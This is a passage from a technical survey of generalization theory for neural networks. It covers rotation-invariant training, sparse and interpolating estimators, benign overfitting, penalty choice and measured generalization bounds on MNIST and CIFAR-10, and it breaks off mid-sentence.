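A learning method is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove that gradient descent is rotation-invariant on any network with a fully connected first layer, if that layer's weights start at zero or are drawn from a distribution that rotation does not change, such as the commonly used independent Gaussians with equal variances.

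The proof is by induction over the training steps and holds for any depth, width and activation function. The first layer uses the inputs only through the products w·x, so rotating both the inputs and the initial first-layer weights changes neither these products nor anything in the later layers. The gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it rotates with them. After every step, the first-layer weights are therefore a rotated version of the weights from training without rotation, and the predictions are the same. Since the rotated initial weights are as likely as the original ones, rotating the data alone does not change the distribution of predictions.

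Such a method cannot favour functions of a few inputs, because "a few inputs" has no meaning after a rotation. Warmuth and colleagues show the cost with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another. For d = 4 the rows are

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,1,-1),\quad(1,1,-1,-1),\quad(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Each row is an input vector, and the target is one of the columns after the first, so a single input coordinate gives the correct answer every time. A rotation turns the rows into multiples of the coordinate vectors, with one non-zero entry each, in a different place for each row. In that form, the examples seen so far say nothing about an unseen example, except how many labels of each sign remain. After k examples in random order, the expected squared error over all d rows is therefore at least

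$$1-\frac{k}{d-1}.$$

With d = 4 and k = 2, this is 1/3. The two labels seen are equal with probability 1/3, in which case they determine the other two. Otherwise one label of each sign remains, the best guess for each is zero, and the average error over the four rows is 1/2.

This lower bound exceeds the logarithmic rate even when we include the constants. For example, consider the case where d = 1,048,576, there are half as many examples, and the target is a pair of ReLU units with path norm 2, observed without noise. The 2019 upper bound of Barron and Klusowski for the exact minimiser is then 0.125, while a fully connected network trained by gradient descent has an error of at least 0.5, whatever its architecture after the first layer.

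The result also holds when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Suppose the target is $x_1$. For a rotation-invariant method, this target is as hard as a linear function with a random direction. The k training inputs span only k of the d dimensions, so they give no information about the part of the direction outside that span, which has mean squared length 1 − k/d. The risk at a new input is therefore at least 1 − k/d. Warmuth and colleagues state the bound as $(1-k/d)^2$ because they average over the training examples too, and they show that ordinary least squares attains this bound.

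Ng had proved a similar result for classification in 2004. Even if a single input determines the label, a rotation-invariant method needs a number of examples proportional to d in the worst case, while the number needed by logistic regression with a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values grows with log d. In 2021, Li, Zhang and Arora found a target for which rotation-invariant methods need on the order of d² examples, while the number a convolutional network needs does not grow with d.

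The Gaussian prior in McDonald and Barron's first sampling paper has the same weakness. With a small enough variance, it allows fast sampling in every dimension, without the conjecture they needed for the uniform prior. But the prior is the same in every direction, so the resulting estimator is rotation-invariant and cannot reach the logarithmic rate for all sparse targets.

### Where the obstacle does not apply

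Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, adapts the step size of each weight separately. This breaks rotation invariance, so the theorem does not cover Adam, but that alone does not make Adam good at finding the relevant inputs. The theorem also does not cover convolutional networks, because their first layer is not fully connected. Rotation-invariant methods can still work well when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions and the target depends on those directions, as may happen with images.

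In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared neural networks with tree-based methods on 45 tabular data sets, where each column has its own meaning. The tree-based methods predicted better. They split on one input at a time, so they are not rotation-invariant. After a random rotation of the inputs, the networks predicted better than the trees. Adding uninformative inputs also hurt a plain fully connected network more than it hurt the trees. These results fit the theory, but the data sets had many more examples than inputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rotation invariance hurts when d > n.

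### Training that favours few inputs

A small change to the architecture removes the obstacle for linear targets. In the "spindly" network of Warmuth and colleagues, also called a diagonal linear network, each input reaches the output through its own chain of two weights. If both are equal to $u_j$, the network computes $\sum_j u_j^2x_j$, which is an ordinary linear function with weights $w_j=u_j^2$. A gradient step of size η changes $u_j$ by $-2\eta u_jg_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $w_j$. The effect on the linear weight is

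$$w_j\ \to\ w_j\,(1-2\eta g_j)^2 .$$

The weights thus change by multiplication, and a relevant weight grows exponentially while the others stay small. If all weights start at 1/d, the relevant one must grow by a factor of d, which takes a number of steps proportional to log d. For the case of one relevant input and no noise, Amid and Warmuth proved in 2020 that the expected squared error after k examples is of order (log d)/k.

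Warmuth and colleagues' proof requires inputs between 0 and 1, so they also derived a lower bound of $\frac14\big(1-\frac k{d-1}\big)$ for rotation-invariant methods when each input is 0 or 1. With $d = 1{,}024$ inputs and $k = 100$ examples, this lower bound is 0.226, while $(\log d)/k$ is 0.069. With 511 examples, the values are 0.125 and 0.014.

The size of the initial weights decides which solution such a network finds. To allow negative weights, let $w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$ with all $u_j$ and $v_j$ starting at a. If the gradient steps are very small, then throughout training

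$$w_j=a^2\big(e^{s_j}-e^{-s_j}\big),$$

where the vector s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. With a large a, only small values of $s_j$ occur and w is nearly proportional to s. Training then leads to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, as in ordinary linear regression started from zero. With a tiny a, a weight of size 1 needs $|s_j|$ near $2\log(1/a)$. An input whose $|s_j|$ is only half as large gets a weight of size about a, which is practically zero. In the limit, the non-zero weights all belong to inputs with the largest $|s_j|$, which is exactly the condition for the smallest absolute sum. Warmuth and colleagues credit Gunasekar and colleagues with proving this kind of result in 2017.

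Convergence to this limit is slow, however. If $|s_j|$ is 90 percent of the largest value, the weight is about $a^{0.2}$, which is still 0.1 when $a$ is 0.00001. Berthier showed in 2025 that training from a small initialization closely follows the Lasso solutions throughout as the penalty decreases, so stopping early acts like a stronger penalty. A diagonal linear network matches the logarithmic rate of sparse linear regression, but it computes only linear functions, so it cannot learn the nonlinear features for which one would use a neural network.

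### Which explicit penalty?

In practice, the usual penalty is weight decay, which penalises squared weights. In a ReLU network, we can rescale a unit with outer weight $c$ and inner weight vector $a$, without changing its output, so that $c^2+\|a\|_2^2$ falls to $2|c|\,\|a\|_2$. At its minimum, the weight decay penalty is therefore proportional to the sum, over all units, of the outer weight's absolute value times the Euclidean length of the inner weight vector.

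This penalty does not change when we rotate the inputs, so gradient descent with weight decay is still rotation-invariant, and the lower bound for the Hadamard problem applies to it in full. For a fixed absolute sum, the Euclidean length is smallest when the weights are spread evenly. Weight decay therefore penalizes combining a little of every input only lightly, whereas fitting a sparse target requires concentrating the weight on a few inputs.

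A penalty on $|c|\,\|a\|_1$, the path norm of the unit, does distinguish single inputs from mixtures. E and colleagues use this penalty in their bound. Their theorem assumes an exact minimiser of the penalised error, which is difficult to find.

Results about weak penalties also describe the global minimum without showing that training reaches it. *Regularization Matters* (2018) studies classification with the logistic loss and networks whose output scales with a power of their weights. As the penalty tends to zero, the global minimum's margin, which measures how clearly the network separates the categories, approaches the largest possible for the size of its weights. The resulting error bound depends on this margin and the depth, but not on the width.

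### Flat minima in high dimension

Even without a penalty, the step size also limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum with curvature λ in some direction, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so gradient descent with a large step size can settle only in flat minima. Many researchers have proposed that this flatness explains why overparameterised networks predict well.

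Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested this idea for networks with one hidden layer and noisy data. They call a minimum stable if its largest curvature is at most 2/η. Stable minima do generalise, in the sense that the gap between training error and test error goes to zero as n grows. But the rates become very slow in high dimension. Up to logarithms, the upper bound on the squared error is of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d^2+6d+3)}$, and the minimax lower bound for the corresponding class of functions is of order

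$$n^{-2/(d+1)} .$$

With a million examples and constants set to 1, the lower bound is 0.08 for 10 inputs and 0.76 for 100 inputs, while $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001. If the error falls at the rate of the lower bound, halving it with 100 inputs takes about $10^{15}$ times as much data.

Flatness hardly restricts a unit that is active on very few examples. If a ReLU unit has inner weights of length 1 and outer weight c, and is active on a fraction q of the examples, the curvature of the loss with respect to the unit's shift is $c^2q$. With step size η = 0.1, stability therefore requires |c| to be at most 6.3 if the unit is active on half the examples, but at most 141 if it is active on one in a thousand. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many separate caps near its surface, each containing few or no training inputs, and a unit can be active on a single cap. A network can therefore fit the noise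 locally by combining many such units with large weights, and still be in a flat minimum.

Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" and observed it in simulations. In one simulation, gradient descent with a large step size produced units with large weights that were active on very few inputs, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. Adding a penalty on the squared weights reduced the error to about 0.055.

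## Do the rates cover networks that fit noisy data exactly?

The logarithmic risk bounds do not cover networks that fit noisy data exactly. They apply to estimators with a limit or penalty on the weights, which keeps the residuals about as large as the noise. Practitioners often train overparameterised networks until the residuals vanish. These networks interpolate the data, including the noise at every training input, and this requires a norm that grows with the sample size. Some interpolating networks still predict well, but the logarithmic bounds do not explain why.

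### The norm that noise requires

Suppose the true function is zero and the noise consists of random signs. Let N be the smallest path norm with which a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit all n signs. Dividing that network's outer weights by N gives a network with path norm 1 whose correlation with the signs is 1/N. By the Rademacher bound, the best correlation at path norm 1 is on average at most $2\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$. The average of N is therefore at least

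$$\Big(\frac{n}{8\log(2d)}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, this is about 13 for 10,000 observations and 128 for a million. If we use such a norm as V in the risk bound $V(\log d/n)^{1/2}$, its growth cancels the factor $1/\sqrt n$, so more data no longer reduce the bound.

A bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every function in a norm ball cannot show that an interpolator has small risk, however sharp the proof. Suppose the outputs are pure noise with variance σ², and let g be an interpolator that is nearly zero at new inputs, so it predicts almost as well as possible. The function −g has the same norm and also has a test error near σ². But its residuals on the training data are twice the outputs, so its training error is about 4σ². The two errors differ by about 3σ², so any bound that holds for the whole ball must be at least about that large, even though g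 itself has almost no risk.

### Fitting noise with the smallest absolute sum

Linear models with d > n are the best-understood case. Infinitely many linear functions then fit the data exactly. One natural choice is the exact fit whose absolute weights have the smallest sum, which statisticians call basis pursuit. For independent standard normal inputs, Gaussian noise and a sufficiently sparse target, Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that its risk is

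$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\log(d/n)},$$

with a correction of order $\sigma^2/\log(d/n)^{3/2}$.

A rough calculation explains the formula. Let the target be zero and $\xi_i$ the noise, and measure how well input j matches the noise by the sum $\sum_i\xi_ix_{ij}$. About $d\,e^{-t^2/2}$ of these sums exceed $t\sigma\sqrt n$ in absolute value, and this number equals n at $t=\sqrt{2\log(d/n)}$. Basis pursuit uses about n inputs, essentially those that match the noise best. Because the fit w satisfies $w\cdot x_i=\xi_i$ for every i,

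$$\sum_i\xi_i^2=\sum_jw_j\sum_i\xi_ix_{ij}.$$

The left side is about nσ², so the absolute weights must sum to about $M=\sigma\sqrt n/t$. The amounts by which the best matches exceed the threshold roughly follow an exponential distribution, and so do the absolute weights. The mean square of an exponential distribution is twice its squared mean, so the squared weights sum to $2M^2/n=\sigma^2/\log(d/n)$. This sum is the risk because each input has variance 1.

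Chance matches between inputs and noise also produced the log d in the Rademacher bound, where they gave the fit more ways to go wrong. An interpolator has to fit the noise anyway, and better matches let it do so with smaller weights, so the logarithm appears in the denominator instead.

The table compares the formula with $\sigma^2n/(d-n)$, a lower bound that holds for every linear interpolator with these inputs. Both columns are in units of $\sigma^2$.

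| d/n | Basis pursuit, 1/log(d/n) | Lower limit for any interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.000001 |

The first row is an extrapolation, since the theorem applies only when d/n exceeds a multiple of $(\log n)^2$. A risk of 0.01σ² would require d/n to be $e^{100}$, about $3\times10^{43}$. If d stays a fixed multiple of n, the risk of an interpolator cannot go to zero. Wang and colleagues note that d must not grow exponentially with n either, because known lower bounds for sparse regression then prevent the risk from going to zero.

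Extra observations can even hurt. With ten million inputs, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the formula's value from 0.11σ² to 0.14σ². An estimator that does not fit the noise does far better. For a single relevant input and 10,000 observations, the sparse minimax rate of Raskutti and colleagues is about 0.0016σ², roughly ninety times smaller than 0.14σ².

The theorem limits the number of non-zero weights in the target to a constant times $n/\log(d/n)^5$. If the constant were 1, 10,000 observations with d/n = 1,000 would not allow even one non-zero weight. But the condition seems to be stricter than necessary. In simulations with 400 observations and one relevant input, Wang and colleagues found that the error followed 1/log(d/n) closely for normal, log-normal and random-sign inputs.

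Normality does matter in much higher dimensions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) considers one strong input with values 1 and −1, and many weaker inputs with values s and −s. If d exceeds $2n\,2^n$, some noise distribution with variance σ² gives basis pursuit a risk of at least $\sigma^2\log n/9$ with probability at least 1/5. With that many inputs, every pattern of n signs almost certainly appears among the weaker ones, so the total absolute weight needed to fit a set of residuals is the largest residual divided by s. Basis pursuit therefore sets the weight on the strong input mainly to reduce the largest residual, which makes it sensitive to outliers. With normal inputs, it would reduce the average squared residual instead. But the example needs 42 million inputs for 20 observations, so it does not contradict the simulations.

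### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

Gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. When the inputs are independent with equal variance and d is much larger than n, noise adds little to this fit's error, but the fit misses most of the target. If the target is zero and the inputs are normal, its risk is about $\sigma^2n/(d-n)$, close to the lower limit in the table. If the target is a single input with weight 1, the fit loses a share 1 − n/d of it, like any rotation-invariant method. With 400 observations and 20,000 inputs, the error from the lost signal is 0.98, while basis pursuit has an error of 0.26σ². The Euclidean fit has the smaller error only when σ² is above about 4, where always predicting zero is better than either method.

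The Euclidean fit also shows double descent. As the number of inputs d grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak near d = n, then falls again. In the normal example with a zero target, the risk is about 9σ² at d = 0.9n (where the fit is ordinary least squares), 10σ² at d = 1.1n and 0.1σ² at d = 11n. Near d = n there is only about one exact fit, and its weights may be huge, whereas with more inputs there are many exact fits to choose from.

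An interpolator can keep the signal and still absorb the noise if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this precise. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

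$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those have equal variances, and both are smaller otherwise. Let k* be the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times n. Fitting the noise then adds a risk of order

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big),$$

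with upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights. The second is small when many weak directions share the noise. To preserve the signal, $r_0$ must also be small compared with n.

With 10,000 observations, ten directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.0001, k* is 10 and the noise adds about 0.001σ² + 0.01σ² to the risk. The ratio $r_0/n$ is 0.011, so the fit recovers most of the signal. If all million directions had variance 1, the noise would still add only about 0.01σ², but $r_0/n$ would be 100 and the fit would miss most of the signal.

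In infinitely many dimensions, with a fixed distribution of the inputs, the conditions are very restrictive. For variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\log(k+1)^{-\beta}$, overfitting is benign (the risk goes to zero despite the exact fit) only if α = 1 and β > 1. A decay like $k^{-1.1}$ is too fast. The conditions are much less restrictive in finitely many dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting can then be benign even when the variances decay rapidly, if we add a little independent noise to every input coordinate. The number of coordinates must grow faster than n, and the total added variance must be small compared with n but not exponentially small.

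These conditions concern the spectrum of the data, whereas the logarithmic rates assume that the target has a small norm and allow any input distribution on the cube. A data set can satisfy one set of assumptions without the other. Barzilai and Shamir extend the benign case to non-normal inputs and to norms based on the sum of p-th powers of the weights, for p above 1. The required number of weak inputs grows very rapidly as p approaches 1. At p = 1.1, the number must far exceed $n^{5.5}$, which is $10^{11}$ for 100 observations.

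### A norm bound for interpolators only

Norm-based bounds are not useless here. The function −g, which ruined the bound over the whole ball, does not fit the data, so we can exclude it by considering only functions with zero training error. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, did this for linear regression with normal inputs. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. Every interpolator with Euclidean norm at most B then has an expected squared prediction error, noise included, of at most about

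$$\frac{B^2\,T}{n}.$$

They also show that some interpolator has a norm of about $\|w\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, where w is the vector of true weights. The second term is the price of fitting the noise, and it grows as $\sqrt n$. Substituting this norm for B gives

$$\Big(\sigma+\|w\|\sqrt{T/n}\Big)^2.$$

The sample size again cancels in the noise term, but this leaves exactly σ², the error that no predictor can avoid. In the example with a million weak directions, T is 100. If $\|w\|$ and σ both equal 1, the bound is 1.21, of which 1 is noise. Letting n grow while keeping T/n small recovers the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues.

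The argument works only if the bound's leading constant is 1, because a constant of 2 would leave an excess error of σ² however large the sample. According to Koehler and colleagues, the earlier theorem of Srebro and colleagues implies a bound of nearly the same form for general data, but with a large constant and logarithms. Because the norm enters the bound squared, an interpolator whose norm is 10 percent above the minimum has a guarantee of only about 1.21σ², even in the limit. The proof also requires large samples. Its correction factor contains a constant for which Koehler and colleagues give an upper limit of 66, and with that value a correction below 10 percent takes at least 600,000 observations.

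For basis pursuit with inputs of equal variance, the same method is too crude. It bounds the excess error by $\sigma^2\log n/\log(d/n)$, which is 1.33σ² for 10,000 observations and ten million inputs, while the true value is about 0.14σ². Wang and colleagues closed this gap by tracking the Euclidean length of the weights together with their absolute sum. They also needed a very accurate estimate of the smallest absolute sum that fits the noise, because an estimate too large by any constant factor gives only a bound of order σ². Earlier researchers had used estimates that were too large in this way, and some had conjectured that the risk of basis pursuit does not go to zero.

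Koehler and colleagues leave open whether a bound of this kind holds for deep networks.

### Two-layer networks of every width

For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Nonasymptotic theory for two-layer neural networks*, proved a bound that covers narrow and very wide networks at once. Their penalty, scaled variation regularisation, is the one to which weight decay reduces at its minimum: each unit's absolute outer weight times the Euclidean length of its inner weights (here including the shift), summed over all units. For inputs in the unit ball and a target with norm S, the risk of any global minimiser with m units is at most of the order

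$$S^2m^{-(d+3)/d}+(\sigma^2+S^2)\min\Big(\frac{m\,d\log n}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\Big).$$

The first term, the approximation error, falls as m grows. The second, the estimation error, rises until m is about $\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$ and then stays constant.

The estimation error stops rising because the penalty makes many units redundant. Each training input defines a hyperplane that separates the inner weights of units active on that input from those of inactive units. The n hyperplanes create at most $2n^d$ regions. Two units from the same region, with outer weights of the same sign, are active on the same training inputs, so replacing both by their average direction leaves the network's outputs on the training data unchanged. If the two are not parallel, the replacement lowers the penalty, so all such units are parallel at the minimum, and the fit behaves like a Lasso that selects among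 groups of weights. The logarithm of the number of groups is about d log n, which explains that factor.

The next table evaluates the bound for 6 inputs, 1,000 observations and S = σ = 1, with constants of 1.

| Hidden units | Weights | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.41 |

The bound falls, rises and falls again, which Wang and Lin present as double descent. It differs from the linear case in two ways. First, the peak occurs at 40 weights, far too few to fit 1,000 noisy observations, and the penalised estimator does not interpolate at any width. Second, the peak is in an upper bound, which switches from one estimate to another at that point, so the risk itself need not peak.

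The widest network is not always the best choice. The rate exponent is (d+3)/(2d+3) in the first valley, which is larger than the 1/2 in the second. In the same example with 100,000 observations, the bound is about 0.038 at 16 units and 0.053 for very wide networks. But Wang and Lin find that the second valley tends to be lower when the signal is strong relative to the noise.

This theory does not cover the case d > n, because d log n/n then exceeds 1 and the bound for wide networks is vacuous. Counting the groups makes the bound looser than necessary. For inputs of length at most 1, the Euclidean version of the Rademacher argument gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, with no factor of d, for wide networks with limited norm.

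### When a small penalty is harmful

A network can also nearly interpolate the data because its penalty is too weak. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives how the risk depends on the strength λ of weight decay in two simple networks that learn their features. One is the diagonal linear network, whose best fit under weight decay is the Lasso. In the other, every hidden unit squares a linear combination of the inputs, and weight decay favours fits that use few directions.

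The inputs are independent normal variables, and the i-th largest coefficient of the target has a size proportional to about $i^{-\gamma}$, with γ above 1/2. Both networks follow nearly the same laws if we define an effective sample size $n_e$, equal to n for the diagonal network and n/d for the quadratic one. With noisy data, a very small penalty and $n_e$ between 1 and d, the risk is of the order

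$$n_e^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}+\rho(n_e/d).$$

The first term shrinks as the network learns more of the target. The second comes from fitting noise and grows with the sample size. This second term is 1/log(d/n) for the diagonal network, the same as for basis pursuit, and $(n_e/d)^{2/5}$ for the quadratic network. Overfitting becomes harmful when the second term dominates. With γ = 1 and a million input variables, this happens in the diagonal network at roughly 2,600 observations or more.

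The risk peaks at order $\lambda^{-2/3}$ when $n_e$ is about d, so reducing λ by a factor of 1,000 makes the peak 100 times higher. Beyond the peak, the risk falls as $d/n_e$. For the quadratic network, the peak occurs at about d² observations, which is a million for 1,000 inputs.

A penalty of order $\sqrt{n_e/d}$, up to logarithms, removes the harmful phase and the peak. The risk is then of order

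$$n_e^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}\quad\text{for } n_e \text{ up to } d^{2\gamma},\qquad \frac d{n_e}\quad\text{beyond},$$

again up to logarithms in the diagonal case. No estimator has a better rate, even one that knows the distribution of the targets. For γ = 1 the first exponent is 1/2, as in the logarithmic bounds. If we set constants to 1 and include the logarithm, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 with a million inputs lowers the risk of the tuned diagonal network from 0.037 to 0.012. With a negligible penalty, the noise term rises from 0.22 to 0.43.

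The derivation is partly heuristic because it uses equations proved only for a fixed penalty and a fixed ratio of $n_e$ to $d$. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations hold more widely, and their simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agree closely with the predictions. When $d > n$, though, only the diagonal network, which computes linear functions, benefits from the tuned penalty. The quadratic network then has an effective sample size below 1. At that size, even the best possible estimator learns almost nothing about the quadratic network's targets, which have no preferred directions among the inputs.

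## What do measurements on trained networks show?

Norm-based bounds computed from the weights of trained networks are usually vacuous, often by many orders of magnitude. Recent non-vacuous bounds either depend on how far the weights moved from their random initialization or do not use weight norms at all. The fall in test error with sample size is consistent with an exponent of 1/2, but other exponents fit nearly as well. Most of this evidence comes from data with fewer input variables than examples. On gene-expression data, where d exceeds n, simpler methods have done better than neural networks in large comparisons.

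### Norms that grow with the data

A norm-based bound on the gap between training and test error is typically a norm of the weights divided by √n, so it shrinks with more data only if the norm grows more slowly than √n. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on samples of increasing size and found that the norms grew so much that several published bounds rose with n while the test error fell. In a deep network, slow growth in each layer can cause this. If the norm of each of six layers grows as $n^{0.1}$, the product grows as $n^{0.6}$, and the bound grows as $n^{0.1}$.

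A loose bound could still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap. In 2020, Jiang and co-authors trained more than 10,000 convolutional image networks with varied training settings and checked how well about 40 measures predicted this gap. For some norm-based measures, networks with larger norms tended to generalise better.

Path norms are not inflated by poorly scaled units. But when Gonon and co-authors computed them in 2024 for standard networks trained on ImageNet, the resulting bounds were still many orders of magnitude too large to be informative.

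*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports values for a test error bound based on layer norms. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound is 314 million percent and the measured error is 0.50 percent. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the bound is $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent and the measured error is 5.84 percent. If the norms stayed fixed and the bound fell as 1/√n, the MNIST bound would reach 100 percent only with about $10^{13}$ times as many examples.

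The usual loss function, cross-entropy, contributes to these values. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. If there are two categories and the correct one scores 5 higher than the other, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling both scores raises the difference to 10 and lowers the loss to 0.000045 without changing the predicted category. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights even after the network classifies every example correctly.

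One remedy is to control the norms during training. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates its bounds on CIFAR-10 networks whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of 1, and calls this standard practice when evaluating such bounds. The resulting values apply to networks trained under that constraint, and an ordinary network may have a far larger bound.

### Measuring from the initial weights

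Much of a wide network's norm comes from its random initial weights, which contain no information about the data. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore replace the path norm with

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m |c_j|\,\big\|a_j-a_j^{(0)}\big\|_2 ,$$

where $c_j$ is the outer weight of unit j, $a_j$ its trained inner weight vector and $a_j^{(0)}$ the initial one.

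ReLU networks with one hidden layer were trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in 13,007 MNIST images, and airplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each image was a vector of 1,024 inputs, rescaled to a Euclidean length of 1. The widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The widest network had 268 million inner weights, about 20,000 per example. With all constants included, the new bound on the generalization gap was the only one in the comparison that stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks.

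The starting point matters because the ordinary path norm grows with width even before training. Lei and Xie used Kaiming initialisation, which usually draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. By a rough calculation, the path norm, again with Euclidean lengths, then starts at about $1.6\sqrt m$, which is 13 for 64 units and 817 for 262,144. The main term of the corresponding bound is 0.48 for the narrowest network and 29 for the widest, and it passes 1 at about 300 units. By contrast, κ starts at zero, and Lei and Xie found that it hardly changed with width.

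Up to constants and a logarithm of the width, their complexity bound is

$$\frac{\|c\|_2}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m \phi\big(a_j^{(0)}\cdot x_i\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}.$$

The second term accounts for moving the inner weights. On the MNIST task, its factor in the full bound is at least 0.074, so the bound can be below 1 only if κ is below about 13. The first term accounts for fitting outer weights to the random initial features. Under the usual scaling, it grows as $\sqrt m$ and contributes about 0.006 to the bound for 64 units and 0.40 for 262,144. At about 1.7 million units, this term alone would make the bound vacuous. Lei and Xie's argument that the size of the initial features does not grow with width requires inner weights with a variance of order 1/m. Their lower bound on the complexity contains the first term up to a constant, so a sharper analysis of the same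 class of networks could not remove it.

The result is a real improvement, but a bound below 1 is modest on these tasks. Random guessing between two equally common categories is wrong half the time, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 doesn't guarantee anything better than guessing. Training was also short, stopping once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes through the MNIST data (about 1,000 steps). Longer training would probably move the weights further from their initial values.

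The experiment does not test the logarithm of d either. Lei and Xie measure weights and inputs by Euclidean length, so their bound contains the logarithm of the width and no explicit d. The bound with log d uses sums of absolute values, which are much larger than Euclidean lengths for random weights. With 64 units and the usual scaling, the absolute path norm is about 330 before training. The Rademacher bound $2V\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ is then about 22 if the brightest pixels have value 1. Rescaling the images so that no pixel exceeds 0.1 would only reduce the bound to about 2.2.

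### Bounds that give up weight norms

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compute each layer's effective rank, which is the number of directions in which its outputs vary appreciably over the data. They multiply this rank by the layer's size and sum over layers to get the "Riemannian dimension" of the trained network. Under a condition on the features, the generalization gap is at most of the order $\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$. They leave this condition as an open problem when the dimension is computed from the training sample alone.

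Wide networks use few directions. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with 4,096 units in each of its later layers, the last six layers had effective ranks between 12 and 22. The next table gives results for residual networks on CIFAR-10. Its last column is $\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$ with n = 50,000 and constants omitted.

| Layers | Weights | Measured gap | Riemannian dimension | Implied bound |
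|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 269,000 | 0.075 | 8.8 million | 13.3 |
| 32 | 463,000 | 0.070 | 10.0 million | 14.1 |
| 44 | 657,000 | 0.063 | 6.3 million | 11.3 |
| 56 | 851,000 | 0.064 | 5.2 million | 10.2 |
| 74 | 1,142,000 | 0.062 | 3.2 million | 8.0 |
| 110 | 1,724,000 | 0.058 | 2.6 million | 7.2 |

The dimension follows the measured gap well here, with a rank correlation of 0.89, whereas the weight count's correlation with the gap is −0.94. But the bound is vacuous in every row, and the dimension is larger than the weight count it was supposed to improve on.

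The dimension also fails to rank the networks by their gap on MNIST. As the width grew from 64 to 4,096, the dimension fell steadily from 64 million to 48 million, but the gap was 0.0205 at the smallest width and 0.0210 at the largest, with no clear trend between them. The rank correlation between dimension and gap over the seven networks is −0.07. For a measure based on spectral norms, with values around $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$, it is 0.29. With so few networks and such small differences in the gap, we can't conclude much from either correlation. Li and Xu's measure shrinks as networks grow, which few norms do, but it doesn't yet provide a usable guarantee.

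Bazinet and colleagues get much smaller error bounds by using a second, simpler model. If the original network is wrong about an image and the simpler model is right, the two must disagree. The original network's error is therefore at most the simpler model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, which we can estimate from unlabeled images. All the bounds in the next table hold with 99 percent probability.

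| Basis of the bound | MNIST, % | CIFAR-10, % |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the layers | 314 million | $3.8\times10^{21}$ |
| Partition of the input space | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Simpler model with a short description | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| Randomised simpler model | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Model trained on a random part of the data | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Measured test error | 0.50 | 5.84 |

In the third row, the simpler model starts from a network trained on 20 percent of the MNIST training data, or half of the CIFAR-10 data. Further training on the remaining data can change it only in ways that take about 40 bytes to describe. Because the bound counts only these bytes, it limits the simpler model's MNIST error to 2.45 percent, and disagreement adds 1.00 point. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 20.2 percent, and disagreement adds 14.9 points.

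The method in the best row is close to ordinary testing, because the simpler model is trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. The resulting guarantee is valid and useful, but it does not explain why the original network predicts well. A small enough norm bound would explain this, because it would identify a property of the weights that is responsible.

### Does the error fall as one over the square root of n?

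Even a vacuous bound might have the right exponent. Golestaneh and colleagues tested this alongside their lower bound for deep networks. They trained networks on growing samples and fitted two curves to the test error,

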